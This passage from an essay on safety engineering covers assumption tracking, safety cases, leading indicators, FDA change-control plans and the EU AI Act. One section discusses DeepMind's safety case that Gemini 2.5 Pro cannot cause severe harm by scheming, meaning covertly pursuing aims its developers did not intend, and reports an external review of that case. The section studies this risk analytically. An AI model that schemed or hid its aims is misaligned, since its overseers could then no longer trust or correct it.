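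4. Add a control. Pilots can switch to a mode that shows nearby traffic but gives no instructions.
5. Write down what the control takes for granted. Pilots will use this mode only during take-off or on final approach to parallel runways.

The safety measure in step 4 created the assumption in step 5. If pilots leave the mode on while cruising, TCAS will not give them instructions for avoiding a collision, so someone has to check how they use the mode.

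Engineers then ask whether each assumption could fail during the system's lifetime. Leveson accepts only two answers, possible and impossible. She distrusts early estimates of probability because people tend to rate an event as unlikely when they can't easily imagine a cause. She has investigated many accidents in which engineers had dismissed the hazard as improbable and provided no protection against it. Answering "possible" keeps the hazard on the list without committing the company to expensive measures.

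Engineers can protect some assumptions by design, for example with an interlock that forces two steps to happen in the right order. For others, they can name a future event, such as the arrival of a faster aircraft, that will trigger a new analysis. The rest need regular checks. Engineers record each assumption, how and when someone will check it, and the planned response if it has failed. Agreeing on the response beforehand makes it harder for managers to explain away a bad result. Leveson also suggests that people outside the project may need to do the checking, because project managers are under pressure to meet other goals.

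In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after several such assumptions had failed. The safety arrangements relied on two air traffic controllers being on duty, and on airlines training pilots to obey TCAS if a controller contradicted it. But the Swiss control centre had for some time not kept two controllers on duty at night, and one of the airlines involved had long neglected the training. Apparently either nobody was responsible for checking the training, or whoever was responsible was not doing it.

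### A full entry for the passenger airbag

The table shows an entry that a carmaker could have written around 1990, before passenger airbags became common. The thresholds and deadlines are illustrative.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The airbag hits someone in the space it inflates into |
| Assumption | The front passenger is an adult sitting at least 10 inches from the airbag cover |
| Signal A | Share of children under 13 who travel in the front seat, from roadside counts |
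| Threshold A | More than 1% |
| Response to A | Do not sell the airbag until it passes tests with child dummies close to it |
| Signal B | Death or severe neck injury of a front passenger in a crash below 15 mph in which the airbag inflated |
| Threshold B | One case confirmed by investigators |
| Response to B | Warn all owners within two weeks to seat children in the back; start a redesign within 90 days |
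| Timing | A before the first sale and then yearly; B within 30 days of each crash |
| Person responsible | The head of field safety, who reports to the board and not to the airbag programme |

Signal A would have stopped the sale. Even in 1995, 26% of the youngest children in the crash records that NHTSA examined were in the front seat, as were 39% of those aged 8 to 12. Counting children in passing cars is inexpensive, but it tests only part of the assumption, so the carmaker would need a separate survey of how close adults sit.

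Signal B comes later, but it doesn't require anyone to guess who the victims will be. Its threshold should be a number of cases, not a rate. By November 1996, passenger airbags had killed 1.1 children per million vehicles, so a threshold of two per million would still not have been reached. A threshold of one confirmed death would have triggered a response in 1993, when few cars had passenger airbags.

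The entry omits one useful response, offering existing owners a switch, because a carmaker could not have promised this without the regulator's agreement. If a planned response needs permission, the company should get it in advance.

Evidence that the method works is limited. Leveson reports that Dokas and colleagues used a related procedure at a drinking water plant and identified 43 warning signs, of which the plant was already using six. Managers and staff considered 14 important enough to add to their safety system. A structured search can therefore find useful signs that experienced people have missed, but this result does not show that the plant became safer. Leveson also says documenting the assumptions behind TCAS took a reasonable amount of effort, though she acknowledges that her experience is not scientific proof.

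### Safety cases and the indicators that contradict them

A safety case shows which conclusions depend on each assumption, which a list of assumptions does not. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) defines a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use and setting. The developer divides the main claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence, such as a test or a calculation. Newer safety cases also record "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false. The developer has to answer each one or openly accept the remaining risk.

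If engineers write the safety argument first, they can see what evidence they still need, whereas an argument written last tends to rely on whatever evidence the company already has. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) reports that carmakers often put the argument together at the end of development, and that some engineers read ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic safety in cars, as allowing this. UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, can be read as making the safety case the basis for development.

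UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators. Koopman, who helped write the standard, ties each indicator to a claim in the safety case, so crossing the indicator's threshold shows that the claim is false even if nobody has been hurt. Suppose a robotaxi company claims that its cars, after stopping for a school bus, drive on too early at most once in 100,000 encounters. If so, the chance of two or more early departures in the first 1,000 encounters would be about 1 in 20,000. Two early departures would be strong evidence against the claim, whether or not a child was nearby. The company would have to correct the cars, restrict them, or withdraw the claim and every conclusion that depends on it.

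Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, give each indicator a metric, a threshold and an exposure (the period or number of events to measure). Their example is an aircraft that uses cameras to steer itself along the runway. The target is at most one departure from the side of the runway per million taxi operations.

This indicator is hard to use alone. An aircraft that exactly met the target would still leave the runway two or more times in a million operations about 26% of the time. An aircraft that left the runway twice as often as allowed would still pass, with fewer than two departures, about 41% of the time. Denney and Pai therefore add indicators for individual safeguards, such as how often the camera system fails to disengage when it should. Safeguards usually fail more often than aircraft leave the runway, so these indicators reveal problems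 sooner.

Such indicators can also reveal what Denney and Pai call practical drift. An operator might keep the camera system engaged longer so aircraft clear the runway faster. If no accident follows, the change looks like an improvement, and the operator may relax another safeguard. Each step reduces the safety margin the regulator approved. Denney and Pai use illustrative figures, so their example explains the method but does not show how well it works at an airport.

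A safety case also has to examine whether the requirements themselves are right. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, write that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to check software against its safety requirements. They trace the accidents, including the 737 MAX crashes, to earlier mistakes in setting those requirements. Proving that the software met its specification would not have corrected Boeing's assumptions about pilots.

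### A safety case with no stated limits

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by "scheming", or covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that the model would need both exceptional stealth and awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that tests indicated it did not have enough of both.

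Six outside reviewers spent about one day a week for three months on DeepMind's safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the case stated neither how long it would remain valid nor what behaviour would invalidate it. This is a serious gap because AI companies work to make their models more capable, and some of the abilities that would undermine the safety case also make a product more useful. DeepMind also needs an indicator for its assumption that, if a model stays below a warning threshold, no model developed before the next regular test will reach the critical level of capability that the warning is meant to precede.

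The reviewers also could not tell from the safety case whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. If a research team starts using a model under a safety case without stated limits, and someone later connects the model to the company's email, nobody can tell whether the safety argument still applies.

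The reviewers also challenged the premise that ordinary oversight stops all but the stealthiest people from causing severe harm. One of their examples is the CrowdStrike update, which did enormous damage without any stealth. The other is a faulty software release that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. This example is weaker because the loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm.

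The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and making its structure unusually explicit. They had little contact with the company, which may have had unpublished answers. They also could not establish whether DeepMind used the safety case to decide on deployment or wrote it only as research. The missing limits would be much more serious if a deployment decision relied on the safety case.

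### Arguments that change with the evidence

Some researchers want to keep safety cases current by linking them to operating data, so that new results strengthen a claim, weaken it or reopen it for review. In papers from 2025 and 2026, researchers describe building parts of such systems, but their experiments used models and stored data, not products in service.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of a robot that inspects nuclear storage sites. The robot slows down when radiation passes one threshold and stops at a higher one. The researchers checked this behaviour mathematically and wrote software that regenerates part of the safety argument whenever an engineer changes the properties to be checked. They left monitoring the robot in operation and handling later updates to future work.

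Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, came closer to real conditions by testing an object detector on photographs taken from cars. Their method estimates a separate success rate for each combination of weather and light, rather than relying on one overall rate.

| Conditions | People in the images | Detected | Share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65% |
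| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 23% |

An indicator based on the overall rate would miss the problem in fog, because fog is rare. With only 22 cases, the true rate in fog could be from about 8% to 45%, but even 45% is far below 65%. The method also depends on recognising the conditions correctly. When Herd and colleagues deliberately labelled some clear-day results as foggy, the estimate for fog became too optimistic. The experiment shows that the method can expose a weakness in a detector, but not that it would make a car safer.

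Other recent work mainly proposes ways to organise the task. Loba and colleagues describe a life cycle for safety arguments and illustrate it with a vehicle that leaves the conditions it was designed for. Chen and colleagues, one of whom works at the self-driving company Wayve, offer a template for finding the claims that a self-driving car needs. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes six levels of trustworthiness for robots, and the highest requires safety to last through controlled changes. It also points out that stopping immediately can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load, so switching it off is not always a safe response to a failed check.

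### Predetermined change control plans for medical AI

In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This works poorly for AI software that a company wants to retrain often. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a plan for future changes together with the device. The agency's final guidance for AI, issued in December 2024, recommends that a plan contain three parts:

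- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the company intends to make. It explains whether each will be automatic or manual, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
- The modification protocol sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and how the company will release and monitor the update.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

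Suppose a company sells software that flags bleeding in brain scans, and plans to retrain it for a new type of scanner. The new version detects bleeding in 190 of 200 test scans, or 95%, with a 95% confidence interval starting at about 91%. But if only 20 of those scans came from the new scanner and the software caught 19, the true rate on that scanner could be as low as about 75%. The protocol should therefore specify both the pass mark and how many scans must come from the new scanner. The company has to set these before it sees the results, because otherwise it could choose a test that the new version happens to pass.

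If the new version fails, the company can't release it under the plan. The company must submit a new application to use the software for a different medical purpose, to make a significant change that the plan doesn't cover, or, generally, to change the plan itself. A plan for retraining would suit software like Epic's revised sepsis model, which hospitals adapt to their own patients. Such a plan would probably not have covered Epic's decision to change the definition of sepsis that the model learned from.

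The FDA's January 2021 action plan for medical AI mentions that in February 2020 the agency authorised software that guides staff in taking ultrasound images of the heart, along with a plan for future modifications. This early case shows that a company and the agency can agree on such a plan. To judge whether plans improve care, outsiders would need to know how many updates companies released under them, how many failed the protocol and how patients did afterwards. Companies hold much of this information because the FDA does not review the results of each covered update before its release.

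### Planned changes and monitoring under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has a similar provision for "high-risk" AI, which includes systems used in hiring and in some safety equipment. Before selling such a system, a provider must assess whether it meets the law's requirements, and must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. If the system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider specified in the original assessment and technical documentation do not count as substantial.

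The main difference is who checks the plan. The FDA reviews it before authorising the device, whereas the AI Act lets providers of many high-risk systems, including hiring software, do the assessment themselves. A provider could therefore approve its own overly broad description of future changes, and an authority might not examine it until something went wrong.

The AI Act has stricter requirements for the period after release. Providers must collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written monitoring plan. They must also report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 if someone has died. Providers could use this information for leading indicators, but the Act does not require them to set a threshold and response for every assumption.

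None of this has been properly tested yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date will come under the duties only if their design changes significantly. This spares providers from reassessing old products but could discourage them from improving them.

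### Assumptions nobody knows they are making

The main objection to all these methods is that people can't record assumptions they don't know they are making. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) raise this objection in *Proven In Use* when discussing the argument that a component with a good record will be safe in a new product. Designers may unknowingly rely on some feature of the component's original environment, and even a thorough review can miss this. Their example is the first Ariane 5 rocket, which failed in 1996. Its navigation software had worked on Ariane 4 but could not handle a value produced by the new rocket's higher horizontal speed.

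The objection is correct that no list can be complete, but many dangerous assumptions are already known to somebody. Researchers had studied children in front of inflating airbags by 1972, and Boeing had written down what it expected of pilots. According to Leveson, tests had disproved an assumption about the seals on the space shuttle Challenger years before its fatal launch, but nobody had recorded this in the database at the centre that made the launch decision. A record with a named person responsible for it could have helped in these cases, even without revealing anything new.

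Outsiders can also find assumptions that designers overlook. Reviewers identified several in DeepMind's safety case in four person-months. They had no stake in the original argument and looked for counterexamples instead of further support. But they may share other beliefs with the designers, particularly if they trained in the same field.

Some checks work without anyone knowing which assumption is wrong. Any death in a mild crash would trigger signal B in the airbag entry, whether the victim was a child, a short driver or someone the designers had never considered. Leveson recommends a complete review of the safety process whenever a hazard occurs that engineers thought they had prevented. Such a hazard can occur before anyone is hurt, as when two aircraft come too close but do not collide. This approach is much weaker for a chatbot, because its maker seldom learns what happened to the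 user.

Designers can also limit the damage without knowing the cause. The revised 737 MAX software restricts how far MCAS can move the stabilizer in total, whatever activates it. A safeguard meant for mechanical faults made the Cruise robotaxi stop dragging the pedestrian. Such limits don't depend on predicting the exact sequence of events, so they are the best reply to the objection. They still rely on assumptions, such as what counts as a safe distance or speed.

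A long list of assumptions can create false confidence, and people may stop looking for what is missing. Leveson recommends asking after every unexpected accident why the indicators gave no warning. If an assumption was missing from the list, the same gap in the analysis may have hidden others.

### When a correction should need new approval

A regulator that reviews every correction may catch a bad one, but people remain exposed to the original fault during the review. Suppose a fault injures two people a month and the review takes three months. A working correction would have prevented six injuries in that time. Suppose also that one correction in ten is bad, that a bad one would injure 20 people before the company withdrew it, and that the review catches half of the bad ones. The review then prevents one injury on average (0.1 × 0.5 × 20), so it does more harm than good. If a bad correction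 would injure 500 people, the review prevents 25 injuries on average, which clearly justifies the delay.

A staged rollout reduces the number of people a bad correction can reach. The case for prior review is therefore strongest when a company has to change everything at once, or when harm would take too long to appear in a small group.

The harm from waiting also depends on whether people can do without the system. The FAA could take 20 months to review the 737 MAX because the grounded aircraft put no passengers at risk, but a patient who needs a defibrillator cannot safely go without one for that long. A plan approved in advance is especially useful for products like defibrillators, because the company can do much of the testing before a correction becomes urgent.

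A reasonable rule would let companies restrict a system immediately but require approval before they expand it again. Waymo could take its cars off freeways within hours, but would need evidence to bring them back. The rule works well for systems that people can replace with something else, but less well for protective devices, because restricting an airbag or an emergency brake removes protection. Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking was such a restriction, and it increased the speed of a fatal impact.

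Slow approval also changes how engineers behave. Ariane 5 did not need the function that failed, but its engineers left it in place to avoid requalifying the component. According to Leveson, slow reviews at NASA could lead engineers to work around the approval process, and this contributed to the loss of Columbia. She suggests treating a rise in approval times as a leading indicator and making someone responsible for finding the cause.

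Regulators could track the same figure, and how many corrections they reject or send back for changes. If a regulator has found nothing wrong in several years, its reviews may be adding only delay, although companies may be preparing their corrections more carefully because they expect a review.
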